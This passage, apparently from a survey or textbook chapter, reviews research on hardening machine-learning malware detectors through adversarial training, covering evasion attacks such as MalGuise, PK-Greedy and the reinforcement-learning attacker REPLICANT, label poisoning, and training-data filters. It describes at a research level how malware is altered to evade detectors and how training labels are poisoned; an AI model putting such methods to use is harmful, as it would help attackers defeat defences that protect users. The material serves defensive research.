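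Random alterations saved little time. The guided attack took only 12–20% longer than the random version for moved code and added bytes, and it was nearly four times faster for replaced instructions.

### Training on cheaper attacks

More usefully for vendors, training did not require the attack at full strength. Training with one pass of the moved-code attack per file cut the success rate of the full 200-pass attack from 90% to 30%. Three passes cut it to 16%, and ten cut it to 9% but took more than three times as much computing time as one. Training on files enlarged by 1% also protected against versions enlarged by 3% or 5%.

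Stronger training attacks made the detector worse when they added bytes to files. When Lucas and colleagues included training files that had grown by up to 5%, the detector caught only 17% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the attack success rate rose to 94%. As in the worked example, this can happen because training weakens the evidence that separates harmless from malicious files. The developer then has to set a very high threshold to avoid false alarms, and altered malware can easily score below it.

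The 5% in the table is also a best case, because the model had trained on that attack. Protection against the other two attacks was weaker. Against a model trained on all three at once, the attacks had success rates of 14% for moved code, 13% for replaced instructions and 21% for added bytes.

### What the protection costs

The model trained on all three attacks caught 91.2% of ordinary malware, compared with 96.1% for the original, so it missed 49 more of every 1,000 samples. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much of the incoming malware has been modified by an evasion tool.

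Let a be the share of malware that arrives with moved code. If the measured success rates apply to all malware, the original detector catches 0.961 × (1 − 0.90a) of the total and the hardened one catches 0.912 × (1 − 0.14a). By this rough estimate, the hardened detector catches more once a exceeds about 7%. For replaced instructions, which rarely fooled the original, the break-even point is about 37%. A vendor whose customers mostly meet mass-produced malware could reasonably decide against the hardened detector, or run it alongside the original for customers who face targeted attacks.

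Most of the protection appeared within the first fifth of the training run, but at that point the models trained on moved code caught only 89.8% of ordinary malware. Much of the remaining training restored performance on unmodified files. Stopping as soon as the attack success rate looked good would therefore have produced a noticeably worse detector.

Adversarial training also takes a lot of computing time, and the vendor needs it again whenever it retrains to keep up with new malware. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, a 2024 follow-up by Lucas, Lin and colleagues, puts the training time for the model trained on all three attacks at about 15 million processor-seconds, or 174 days on one processor. Testing a detector against the attacks took another 17 days on average.

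Their faster alternative trains on altered files that would not run. It overwrites blocks of bytes that strongly influence the model with the most misleading values it can find. It also randomly hides parts of the input during training, which makes the model less likely to depend on a few bytes. Training the best detector this way took about 0.9 million seconds. The detector caught 96% of ordinary malware, and no attack in the test succeeded more than 17% of the time, compared with 33% for the earlier model trained on all three attacks.

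A defender can train on broken files because the aim is only to change how the model weighs bytes. The reported result is probably somewhat better than it would be on new data, because the researchers trained 375 versions with different settings and chose the best one using the same attacks and the same 100 files that they then used to report its success. The processor time for the chosen version also excludes the time spent training the other 374 and the several months it took to attack them all.

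### Newer attacks

Since 2023, researchers have developed attacks that alter the order in which a program's parts call one another. The strongest, MalGuise, is a black-box attack that needs only the detector's score. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, reproduced a success rate of over 90% against a standard MalConv at a false positive rate of 1%. That model had not been adversarially trained, so the result is little evidence of how the hardened detectors of 2023 would have done.

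Li and colleagues also tested MalGuise on a different kind of detector, which turns each program into an image and adapts every month to new malware. The attack succeeded only 13% of the time, probably because small local edits barely change the image. Training the detector on malware that MalGuise had altered lowered this to 5% and reduced detection of ordinary malware by at most four percentage points. The researchers made these samples once, against the undefended detector, so a fixed batch of samples can help when the attack is already fairly weak.

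Also altering the older malware in the training set was not worthwhile. The success rate fell only to 3%, while detection of ordinary malware dropped by 32 to 44 percentage points and each monthly update took 18.4 hours instead of about 46 minutes.

PGD fooled the same detector every time. In this test, PGD changed the image's pixels directly, and the altered images need not correspond to any working program. The experiment is still informative about training on attacks that take less computation. Among models trained on small pixel changes, even the best was fooled about 70% of the time by changes four times as large, at a false positive rate of 2%. Training on the larger changes cut the attack's success rate to 9%. In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, training on small increases in file size had protected MalConv against larger ones. Developers therefore cannot assume that training on a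 less computationally demanding version of an attack will be enough, and have to test the hardened model against the full version.

The choice of detector may matter as much as adversarial training. Ponte and colleagues compared 30 Windows detectors, none of them adversarially trained, under black-box attacks that replaced or inserted anything from a few bytes to several megabytes. Their robustness score, which has a maximum of 1, reflects how much altered malware a detector still catches as the changes grow. MalConv scored 0.18, although it was nearly perfect on unaltered files. A decision-tree model using expert-designed features, like the EMBER2024 detector, scored 0.80.

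That is a strong result for a model without any special defence, but it comes partly from the test design. The researchers tried every altered file on every detector, including files that the attack had tailored to a different model. When Jurečková and colleagues aimed their attack tool directly at tree-based detectors with similar features, 77% to 96% of the altered samples evaded detection before retraining. Expert features make evasion harder for an attacker who prepares malware against some other detector, but they protect much less against one who can query the detector itself.

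## Why training against one attack often fails against another

Most of the tests described so far used the same attack to train a detector and to test it, but real attackers can use a different one. Two studies, one of Android apps and one of Windows programs, tested detectors against a different attack from the one used in training. Both found cases in which the protection disappeared almost completely.

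### The Rubik study of Android detectors

Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, built a framework called Rubik to test what determines whether adversarial training works. They trained more than 1,000 detectors over six months, varying the data, features, model type and training attack. Bostani's (2025) dissertation, *Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection*, includes such a framework and argues for judging defences by attacks that a real malware author could carry out.

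The experiments used two collections of apps, in which about one app in ten is malicious. DREBIN20 has about 151,000 apps from 2016 to 2018, and APIGraph has about 323,000 from 2012 to 2018. An app counts as malicious in DREBIN20 if at least four antivirus products flag it, and in APIGraph if at least 15 do. Detectors trained on APIGraph often did better, both on ordinary apps and under attack, possibly in part because its stricter label leaves out malware that most products miss.

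The study compared two ways of describing an app as a list of yes-or-no features. The DREBIN features, which share a name with the dataset, cover 1.5 million properties, such as permissions, API calls (requests to Android's built-in functions) and network addresses. The study kept the 10,000 that best separate malware from harmless apps. Any one app has only a few of these, so most of its entries are "no". There are only 379 RAMDA features, and a typical app has a larger share of them.

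They trained three types of model on these features. A linear support vector machine (SVM) adds up one weight per feature, like the detector in the previous section's worked example. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests. A deep neural network can also respond to combinations of features.

The four attacks differ in what the attacker knows and in whether the result has to be a working app:

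| Attack | Attacker's knowledge | What the attack changes | Working app? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Full | Features, guided by the model's gradients | Not necessarily |
| JSMA | Full | The few features with the most influence on the verdict | Not necessarily |
| PK-Greedy | Full | The app, by adding code from harmless apps | Yes |
| EvadeDroid | Verdicts only | The app, by adding code from harmless apps | Yes |

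Bostani and colleagues call PGD and JSMA unrealistic because the altered samples may break rules that a working app must obey. These attacks are faster for developers to use, taking at most 0.09 seconds per altered sample, while the realistic ones take more than 200 seconds. The researchers cut that to about one second by working out in advance how each possible change to an app affects its features. Even so, a single pass through the training data with PK-Greedy could take 15 hours.

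### Relative robustness

Some detectors resist an attack fairly well before any adversarial training. A comparison of final results would then count protection that was already there as a benefit of the training. Bostani and colleagues correct for this. They start from robust accuracy, which is the share of altered malware that a detector still catches. If R_v is the robust accuracy of the ordinary model and R_h that of the hardened one, the gain from training is R_h − R_v percentage points. Relative robustness divides this gain by the largest gain that was possible:

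relative robustness = (R_h − R_v) / (100 − R_v) × 100

If training raises robust accuracy from 20% to 60%, it gains 40 of a possible 80 points and closes half the gap to 100%. A rise from 80% to 90% is only 10 points, but it also closes half the gap.

When every test sample is malware that the detector caught before it was altered, 100 − R is the attack success rate, and relative robustness is the proportion by which training reduces that rate. In the first example, training halves the rate, from 80% to 40%.

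Relative robustness is unreliable when the ordinary model already detects almost all altered samples. If that model misses four of 100 and the hardened model misses two, relative robustness is 50%, but a difference of two samples could easily be chance.

### The same detector under a different attack

With the DREBIN features, training a neural network on PK-Greedy raised its robust accuracy against that attack by 63.6 percentage points over the ordinary model, but raised its robust accuracy against EvadeDroid by only 0.3 points. Both attacks add code from harmless apps and produce working malware, so even a developer who tests against one realistic attack can badly overestimate a detector's robustness.

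Training on JSMA worked much better, although its altered samples need not correspond to any app that could exist. The gain was 59.3 points against PK-Greedy and 48.4 points against EvadeDroid. One likely reason is that a greedy attack picks the most effective change at every step, so it keeps changing the same few features. JSMA also selects influential features, but it can alter them without finding harmless code that contains them.

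Samples that fooled the model more thoroughly did not reliably make better training material. PGD produces altered samples that the model misclassifies with more confidence than those from JSMA. Yet 120 of the 240 models trained on JSMA resisted the realistic attacks better than the corresponding models trained on PGD, so neither method had a consistent advantage. Li and colleagues' Windows detector withstood large PGD changes only after training on large ones, but that experiment used the same attack for training and testing. Making a training attack stronger helps against stronger versions of that attack, but it may not help against others.

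### What it cost a linear model

The researchers measured clean performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of malware that the detector catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is high only if both precision and recall are high. With the DREBIN features, the linear SVM's F1 score fell from 86.1% to 72.6% after training on PGD attacks that changed up to 100 features. The study does not break this fall down into changes in precision and recall. If precision had stayed at 93%, for example, recall would have dropped from about 80% to about 60%.

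Similar training did not lower the neural network's score, which was 88.9% before training and 89.7% after training on PGD with up to 50 changes. The difference comes from how the models store what they learn. A linear model has a single weight for each feature, so lowering a weight to catch one altered sample affects every app with that feature. The next altered sample may then push the weights in another direction and undo the correction. A neural network can treat a feature as suspicious in one combination and harmless in another.

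Training on realistic samples harmed the linear model's performance less than training on PGD did, and its F1 score was still 85.1% after training on PK-Greedy. Bostani and colleagues suggest that PGD explores combinations of features that no app can have, and that shifting the model's boundary to cover them moves it into the region occupied by harmless apps. But the linear model gained far less protection from PK-Greedy than the neural network did.

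An F1 score does not show how many harmless files a detector flags. A detector could keep the same score while catching more malware but raising too many false alarms for a product that needs a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower.

### Why a compact set of features helped

Protection carried over to other attacks more often when the detectors used the 379 RAMDA features than when they used DREBIN features. Training a linear SVM on EvadeDroid raised its robust accuracy against PK-Greedy by 31.7 points with RAMDA, but by only 0.5 points with DREBIN. Among neural networks trained on JSMA, 17 of 20 had a relative robustness above 50% against PK-Greedy with RAMDA, compared with 12 of 20 with DREBIN.

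Bostani and colleagues attribute this to the size of the space that training has to explore. There are about 63 billion ways to choose which five of 379 features to change, and about 13 million times as many with 10,000 features. Training tries only a tiny fraction of these in either case, but in the smaller space the altered samples lie closer together and training leaves an attacker fewer untouched features.

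This may also explain why neural networks trained on EvadeDroid with the RAMDA features resisted both realistic attacks well. EvadeDroid uses only the detector's verdicts, so its search is partly random, whereas PK-Greedy uses the model's weights to target a few weak spots. In a small space, a random search can reach most of the weak spots.

However, both models were worse at detecting ordinary malware with the compact RAMDA features than with the larger DREBIN set. Before any adversarial training, the neural network's F1 score was 82.8% with RAMDA and 88.9% with DREBIN, and the linear model's was 71.3% with RAMDA and 86.1% with DREBIN.

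### Four mistakes in testing hardened detectors

Bostani and colleagues list four assumptions that can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about a defence:

1. *Robust accuracy is enough to compare defences.* It includes whatever resistance the ordinary model already had, so the researchers recommend relative robustness.
2. *An attacker with full knowledge is the worst case.* In most of their tests, neural networks trained on PGD resisted EvadeDroid less well than PK-Greedy, although EvadeDroid sees only verdicts. The two attacks can make different changes to an app, and this mattered more than knowledge of the model.
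3. *Repeating an experiment makes the result reliable.* Large studies cannot afford many repetitions, and identical settings can still give different F1 scores. The researchers recommend fixing the random numbers used in training.
4. *Malware that still works is a realistic test.* The altered program must also meet the other conditions for a realistic attack, such as surviving preprocessing.

The advice on random numbers is the least convincing. Fixing them lets others reproduce a result, but it cannot show whether the result was luck. In the study's own results, for example, a decision tree trained on PGD had a robust accuracy of 58.1% against PK-Greedy when training and attack could each change 50 features. Accuracy was 18.8% at 55 features and 49.2% at 60. There is no obvious reason for it to fall so far with five extra features and then rise again with five more. Several runs with different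 random numbers would show whether the dip was real.

The usual advice is to test a detector against the strongest white-box attack. This is still worth doing, but the second point means that a developer also needs to test against attacks that alter programs in other ways.

### A Windows detector that adapts every month

Li and colleagues found an even sharper split in April 2026. Their detector, AdvDA, is the image-based one from the previous section. One part of the model turns the image into features. Another part learns to distinguish older files from recent ones on the basis of those features, and training adjusts the first part until the second can no longer do so. The features that remain are common to old and new malware, so labelled examples from earlier months stay useful. (The "Adv" in the name refers to this contest inside the model, which involves no attacker.)

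The researchers trained the detector on files from March to May 2024 together with 500 labelled files from a later month, then tested it on malware from the following month. They repeated this five times, ending with December 2024. To harden the detector, they trained it further on samples altered with either PGD, which edits the image, or MalGuise, which edits the program.

| Attack used in training | PGD success | MalGuise success | Ordinary malware caught | Training time per month |
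|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
| PGD, on old and new files | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 hours |
| MalGuise, on new malware | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
| MalGuise, on old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

The figures are averages over the five months and three false positive rates (0.5%, 1% and 2%). In the PGD column, the attack could change each pixel by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255. With a limit of 8 levels, the attack succeeded at least 12.1% of the time against every hardened model.

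In terms of relative robustness, PGD training closed about 97% of the gap against PGD, and the lighter MalGuise training closed about 60% of the gap against MalGuise. Neither helped against the other attack. PGD fooled the MalGuise-trained models every time, as it had the original detector. MalGuise succeeded between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time against the six PGD-trained versions, compared with 12.9% against the original, but its success rate varied so much from month to month that these differences mean little.

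Failing against MalGuise is more serious for a vendor than failing against PGD, because MalGuise produces working malware, whereas an attacker might be unable to turn PGD's altered images into working programs. A developer who borrows the standard PGD method from image recognition could therefore report an excellent result against PGD but gain no protection against MalGuise, the more realistic threat.

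The best choice of training files also depended on the attack. Defending against PGD required altering the older files as well as the new ones; otherwise, the attack still succeeded 28.6% of the time. For MalGuise, altering the older malware did more harm than good. Training took 76.8 times as long as for the original detector, and detection of ordinary malware fell by more than half. Li and colleagues explain that MalGuise makes changes specific to each program, so when altered versions replaced all the older malware, the detector no longer learned from samples that resembled either ordinary malware or the new month's malware.

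The absolute success rates may be underestimates. To compare all the models on the same samples, the researchers attacked only malware that every model had caught before it was altered. One model caught just 31.3% of malware, so the test set shrank to as few as 54 samples in one month and contained mostly malware that was easy to recognise. Less obvious malware, which starts closer to the detection threshold, would probably evade detection more often.

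Li and colleagues propose running two detectors side by side, one trained on each attack, and flagging a file if either detector flags it. An attacker would have to evade both with the same file. They have not tested this, and it would raise more false alarms. If each detector flags 1% of harmless files, the pair flags between 1% and 2%, depending on how often they flag the same ones. Keeping the total at 1% would require stricter thresholds, so each detector would catch less malware.

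### Training covers only the changes it samples

The min-max formula requires the hardened model to withstand every change in the set S, but the training attack tries only some of those changes, and the model learns from the ones the attack finds. An extension of the earlier worked example shows the effect. A malware sample scores 2.0, and the detector flags any score of 1 or more. Adding any of four features common in harmless software lowers the score. A and C each lower it by 0.6, while B and D each lower it by 0.5. The training attack adds only A and B, and retraining reduces the effect of each to 0.2.

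| Features that the attacker adds | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 (missed) | 1.6 (caught) |
| A and C | 0.8 (missed) | 1.2 (caught) |
| C and D | 0.9 (missed) | 0.9 (missed) |

Protection carries over to a new attack to the extent that the two attacks rely on the same features. Repeated rounds of training help if the training attack can switch to other features once its original ones stop working. If it can't add the features that a new attack uses, further rounds don't improve protection against that attack. They also don't help when an attacker gains new capabilities after the detector is finished.

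Bostani and colleagues looked for this overlap by counting how often each feature changed during training and during an attack. For neural networks that resisted both realistic attacks, many of the features that changed most often in training also changed most often in the attacks. They examined only a few models this way, so the evidence is suggestive. They also checked another explanation, that hardened models resist attacks because small changes to an app rarely alter their verdicts. This did not explain the decision tree whose robust accuracy fell from 58.1% to 18.8%, because its verdicts had become slightly more stable.

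The overlap also explains the Windows results. PGD changes every pixel of the image slightly, while MalGuise changes only a few small areas. A model can learn to ignore faint changes across the whole image without learning anything about a large change in one place. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness is a property of a "model-threat pairing" rather than of the model alone.

If coverage is what counts, adding more samples of the same kind should achieve little. Rullo (2026) tested this in *Phantomware* on MalConv, the detector that reads raw bytes, using malware families with only five training samples each. MalConv initially caught one of ten test files from a family called Vflooder. One attack produced 49 altered samples, and after retraining on them the detector caught four. Another attack produced only five samples, but they differed more from the originals, and after retraining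 on them the detector caught all ten. When it was retrained on the pooled samples from the attacks that had helped least, it still caught four.

Ten files are too few for precise comparisons, and they were ordinary members of the family, not files designed to evade detection. The increase in false positives is clearer. The original detector wrongly flagged under 1% of harmless files, but after retraining on samples from all the attacks, the rate rose for most families and exceeded 10% for three of them. Part of the improvement in detection therefore came from the model flagging more files in general, whether malicious or harmless.

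### Cases in which protection does carry over

Some experiments have had better results. In their 2023 work on raw-byte detectors, Lucas and colleagues found that training on one attack could reduce the success of attacks left out of training by up to 65%. Their three attacks have much more in common than PGD and MalGuise do. They edit different parts of a program, but all use the same model's gradients to choose bytes, so they probably exploit some of the same weaknesses.

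The evidence on unrealistic training samples is also mixed. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2022) tested a Windows detector against AIMED, an attack that produces realistic altered malware. The detector's accuracy under attack was 76.25% before hardening, 76.83% after training on PGD and 95.24% after training on AIMED itself. They concluded that unrealistic samples do not help. Bostani and colleagues dispute this as a general rule, and their JSMA result is a clear counterexample. Another is the 2024 work by Lucas and colleagues, who trained on files that would not run. This training worked partly because the researchers had designed the changes to the files to imitate the real attacks more closely.

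The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the 95.24% figure comes from training and testing on the same attack. It does not show that training on AIMED would protect against a different realistic attack. In the Rubik study, training on PK-Greedy did well in the same kind of test but failed against EvadeDroid. Whether the altered samples could be real programs seems to matter less than whether they resemble the next attacker's samples.

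Training against a more varied attack also helps. McFadden and colleagues found that an unfamiliar attack succeeded 16.3% of the time against Android detectors trained on a varied, learned attacker, but 62.4% of the time against those trained on a greedy attacker, although both attackers could make the same set of changes. The pattern extends to network intrusion detection, where *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) found that adversarial training cut the average attack success rate from 56% to 25%, but the benefit varied with the type of attack.

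In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) report the broadest test of hardened Android detectors against an unfamiliar attack. Their white-box attack, designed for yes-or-no features, searches for the fewest changes needed to evade detection. They tried it on an ordinary neural network and seven defended versions. The table shows its success rates against the ordinary network and the three adversarially trained versions.

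| Detector | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 95% | 100% | 100% | 3.1% |
| AT-rFGSM, trained on one fast attack | 51% | 92% | 99% | 6.5% |
| AT-MaxMA, trained on a mixture of attacks | 23% | 65% | 97% | 9.6% |
| PAD-SMA, trained on a mixture and given a second model that looks for altered apps | 36% | 90% | 95% | 10.4% |

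When the attacker could make only a few changes, adversarial training protected the detectors against an attack that none had been trained on, and training on a mixture protected them most. The protection mostly disappeared as the limit on changes rose. A malware author has no particular reason to stop at ten changes, so the right-hand columns are more relevant if the changes are feasible. They may not be feasible, because the attack edits lists of features and the researchers did not build the corresponding apps.

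The last column shows that the hardened detectors flagged two to three times as many harmless apps as the ordinary detector, which is a reason to discount some of their benefit. A fair comparison would set every detector to the same false positive rate, which would lower the ordinary detector's threshold and make it somewhat harder to evade.

PAD-SMA shows that a good test result can overstate how robust a defence is. In an earlier evaluation, none of 15 attacks succeeded more than 16.55% of the time against it, even with no limit on the number of changes. The new attack succeeded 94.56% of the time. Its design explains only part of the difference, because versions of PGD also succeeded between 69% and 80% of the time when Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran them for up to 10,000 steps with settings tuned to each detector. The earlier tests had probably used familiar attacks too weakly.

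Developers can test for this by leaving at least one attack out of training and reporting how often it succeeds. Rullo notes that earlier evaluations of hardened malware detectors often used the same attacks for training and testing. The held-out attack should change programs differently from the training attacks, and the developer has to tune it to the hardened detector and give it enough steps. Otherwise, a low success rate may only mean that the attack stopped too early.

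## An attacker that learns, and a detector that must keep retraining

Most of the attacks described so far search for changes that fool a detector, but they start afresh with each malware sample. Reinforcement learning removes this limitation. In this training method, a program tries actions, receives rewards or penalties for the results and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring the highest rewards. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action in any situation, including ones that never came up in training.

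### An attacker that sees only verdicts

*Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an early attacker that learns to disguise Windows malware. Retraining the detector on the attacker's samples made the next attack 33% less effective. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, report that this trained attacker beat one that chose changes at random by only about two percentage points. On one set of files, the random attacker fooled more commercial antivirus products.

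In August 2026, McFadden and colleagues published REPLICANT, a much stronger attacker for Android malware. At each step, it either adds a piece of code from a harmless app to the malware or submits the result to the detector. It receives a large reward when the detector labels the malware harmless and a small penalty for each addition and each failed submission, so it learns both what to add and when to submit.

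REPLICANT trains against a practice detector, itself trained on different apps from the target, and has no access to the target's scores, features or training data. The researchers built 42 kinds of detector by combining seven types of model, three sets of features and two training years. Pairing every practice detector with every target gives 42 × 42 = 1,764 combinations. The apps came from a collection of 224,965 Google Play apps dating from 2021 to 2024, about one in ten of which is malicious.

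With at most 20 queries per sample, REPLICANT had a mean attack success rate of 78.8% across all the pairings, and it needed 7.4 queries on average. With the same capability set, the best of five earlier reinforcement-learning attacks, which the researchers adapted from Windows malware, reached 73.2%. The strongest earlier attack designed for Android, Pierazzi and colleagues' greedy method APG, reached 65.2%. An attacker that learned nothing and chose at random reached 59.4%, about three quarters of REPLICANT's rate, because adding harmless code fools these detectors so often.

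### Why a policy transfers better than a finished sample

More simply, an attacker could alter the malware until it fools a practice detector and then use the same file against the real target. McFadden and colleagues tested this with the same policies and practice detectors, and the altered files fooled the target only 43.3% of the time.

For example, suppose a malware sample scores 2.0 on both the practice detector and the target, and both flag any score of 1 or more. On the practice detector, adding feature A lowers the score by 0.6 and adding feature B lowers it by 0.5, so a sample with both scores 0.9 and escapes. The target has learned slightly different weights, and A lowers its score by only 0.3, so the same sample scores 1.2 and the target flags it. A policy can continue after the failed submission. If it adds a third feature that lowers the target's score by 0.6, the sample scores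 0.6 and escapes.

A finished sample is a solution for one detector, while a policy contains what the attacker has learned about which additions usually help. The advantage held however much the two detectors differed:

| Difference between practice detector and target | Success of the policy | Average queries | Success of finished samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training apps only | 96.6% | 3.6 | 59.4% |
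| Training year | 96.6% | 3.6 | 59.4% |
| Type of model | 87.4% | 5.8 | 44.7% |
| Set of features | 78.8% | 7.6 | 42.5% |
| All three | 73.0% | 8.5 | 41.3% |
| Average over all 1,764 pairings | 78.8% | 7.4 | 43.3% |

The policy's performance fell more when the target used different features than when it was a different type of model. Some of the code the policy has learned to add may not change any feature the target uses, so those additions would have no effect.

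The comparison favours the policy in one respect, because it gets up to 20 attempts and a finished sample gets only one. On average, the policy overtook the finished samples within three queries. A vendor that could limit attackers to one or two queries would remove most of the policy's advantage. That may be possible for a detector that runs only on the vendor's servers, but an attacker who installs a product on a private machine can test against it repeatedly. According to *Trident* (2026), malware authors already do something similar by hand, often submitting early versions to public scanning services and revising the code until nothing detects it.

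### Training detectors against the learned attacker

A vendor can run REPLICANT against its own detector, with full access to the detector's scores. McFadden and colleagues did this over 15 rounds. In each round, they trained a new attacker against the current detector, collected every altered sample that succeeded during training, added these samples to the training data and retrained the detector. They hardened a second group of detectors in the same way with APG, then tested both groups against white-box versions of both attacks.

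| Attack used in training | REPLICANT's success | APG's success | F1 score in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% | 74.8% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% | 77.3% |

Detectors trained on REPLICANT resisted APG better than detectors trained on APG did, probably again because REPLICANT's attacks are more varied. APG is a greedy attack that keeps adding the same few pieces of code, while REPLICANT tries many combinations as it learns, and the detector trains on all the successful ones.

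Adversarial training lowered performance on clean samples. In the first month after training, the average F1 score was 80.4% for the ordinary detectors, and it was 5.6 percentage points lower with REPLICANT and 3.1 points lower with APG. The effect varied widely between models. A linear SVM fell from 81.7% to 73.7% after training on REPLICANT, while a simple neural network rose slightly, from 79.4% to 80.1%. Bostani and colleagues had found the same contrast between linear models and neural networks. Some models were also less well protected than the averages suggest. APG still fooled one of the other neural networks 51.2% of the time after training on REPLICANT, and training on APG gave the linear SVM no protection, even against APG.

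Each round also produced fewer new samples than the last, because a hardened detector leaves the attacker fewer ways to evade it. In a test on one set of features, the number of new samples fell from about 16,000 in the first round to about 1,700 in the fifth. When the attacker's training was the same in every round, the number fell below 100 by the eleventh. To keep getting new samples, McFadden and colleagues doubled the attacker's training every five rounds. On this schedule, the last ten rounds used 86% of the attacker's total training but produced only 23% of the samples.

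### New capabilities undo most of the protection

In these tests, the attacker and the defender had the same capability set, but a real attacker can find new code to add after the vendor has finished training. McFadden and colleagues call this capability drift and measured it by hardening detectors with only half of the capability set.

While the attacker was limited to the same half, REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time. The researchers then returned the withheld half in five steps, which raised the success rate to 91.3%. Against detectors hardened with APG, the rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%, so the better training method kept a lead of only about five percentage points.

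The withheld half consisted of more code from harmless apps, which the attacker added in the same way as before. Training had apparently made the detectors discount particular pieces of harmless code, but not resist added code in general. This was a white-box test, so an attacker who sees only verdicts would probably do worse. But a vendor cannot train on every piece of harmless code, and developers publish more every day.

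### Three years of new malware

A detector needs updating even without an attacker. McFadden and colleagues found that detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed 35.6% of other malware from that year, 63.8% of malware from 2022 and 95.0% of malware from 2024. These rates are high partly because the study defined malware broadly, counting any app that two antivirus products flagged. Raising the requirement to four products lowered the 2022 figure to 46.9%.

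Old detectors are also easier to fool. REPLICANT's success rate was 70.0% on malware from the target detector's training year and 95.4% on malware from three years later. Evasion therefore compounds the losses from drift. A one-year-old detector catches about 36% of new malware. If REPLICANT can alter 79% of the malware in that share to escape detection, the detector catches only about 8% of new malware.

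The usual remedy is active learning, in which experts regularly label the new samples that are most useful for updating the model. McFadden and colleagues simulated three years of it, with 400 newly labelled apps a month, chosen because the detector was least sure of them. They compared five ways of maintaining a detector:

| Maintenance | Average F1 score over three years | White-box attacker's success | Black-box attacker's success |
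|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training at the start | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training at the start, then active learning | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Robust active learning | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning nearly doubled the F1 score but hardly hindered the attackers. Initial adversarial training stopped them but did little about drift. Combining the two restored most of the accuracy but weakened the protection, because the monthly updates contained no altered malware and gradually shifted the model away from what it had learned about such files.

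In robust active learning, the defender runs one round of REPLICANT each month on the newly collected malware, then retrains on the altered samples together with the ordinary ones. This kept almost all the accuracy of active learning and almost all the robustness of adversarial training.

The near-zero success rates need a large qualification, because the attackers' policies in this test dated from the detectors' original training period and never changed, while the detectors received monthly updates. The fixed white-box attacker fooled the adversarially trained detectors 0.1% of the time, whereas attackers that could learn from the hardened detectors fooled them 9.9% of the time in the earlier test. This difference gives an idea of how much the attacker's ability to learn matters. Robust active learning evidently keeps an updated detector effective against an old attacker, but it is still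 unknown whether it can keep up with one that also retrains every month.

An F1 score of 49% is also poor in absolute terms. Even with 400 expert labels a month, the detector misses a large share of the malware, raises many false alarms, or both.

### When the labels are wrong

Monthly retraining depends on correct labels, and vendors and researchers often take the labels from existing antivirus products. An altered sample that evades those products enters the training data labelled as harmless. Retraining then makes the detector worse at recognising such samples, which is the opposite of what adversarial training is meant to do.

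Košťál and Jureček measured this effect in May 2026. They ran several existing tools on real Windows malware and collected 77,943 altered files in two datasets, one sorted by malware family and the other by type. They did not check whether the altered files still worked. They added some of these files to the training data of new detectors, varying how many they added and what share were labelled as harmless.

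On the family dataset, a detector trained on clean data missed 26.1% of the altered test files. When mislabelled altered files made up 0.5% of the training data, the detector missed 92.8%. Its F1 score on ordinary files was 99.6% in both cases, so a vendor that tested it only on ordinary files would not have noticed the difference.

The same files improved the detector when they had the right labels. For the family dataset, mislabelling one in ten of the added files was still mostly harmless, but mislabelling one in five made the detector clearly easier to evade. For the type dataset, the detector still improved with one in five mislabelled. Automatic labelling therefore does not have to be perfect, but the margin for error is small.

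The jump from 26.1% to 92.8% is probably larger than a vendor would see. The family dataset covers only 17 families, with many similar files, and the detector trained on it caught just 27.5% of the malware in the other dataset. On the type dataset, which is more varied, the detector missed 72.9% of altered files even before any poisoning. The same tools produced both the training and test files, so the detector may have learned to treat traces of those tools as a sign of harmless software.

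An attacker can also target a particular file. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight detectors on labels from 13 antivirus products and planted files that those products labelled wrongly. After retraining, the detectors misclassified 92.08% of 60 chosen programs, half of them malicious and half harmless. The planted files made up 0.06% of the training data per target, or 3.7% for all 60, and the average F1 score on clean files barely changed. In a trial on VirusTotal, the researchers got harmless files labelled as malicious but could not consistently get malware labelled as harmless. The demonstrated risk is therefore greater for software companies whose products a detector might start to block than for users whose detector might let malware through.

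Correct labels do not rule out poisoning either. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, consider an attacker who contributes harmless files that share an unusual pattern. A detector trained on these files may learn that the pattern indicates harmless software, and can then miss malware that contains it.

### Safeguards for the training data

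Defenders can screen files before adding them to the training data. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, tested a filter with three models, one each for a file's byte statistics, its text and libraries, and its structure. The filter admits a file only if all three models agree on it. The filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered poison samples, and the structural model alone stopped 94.2%.

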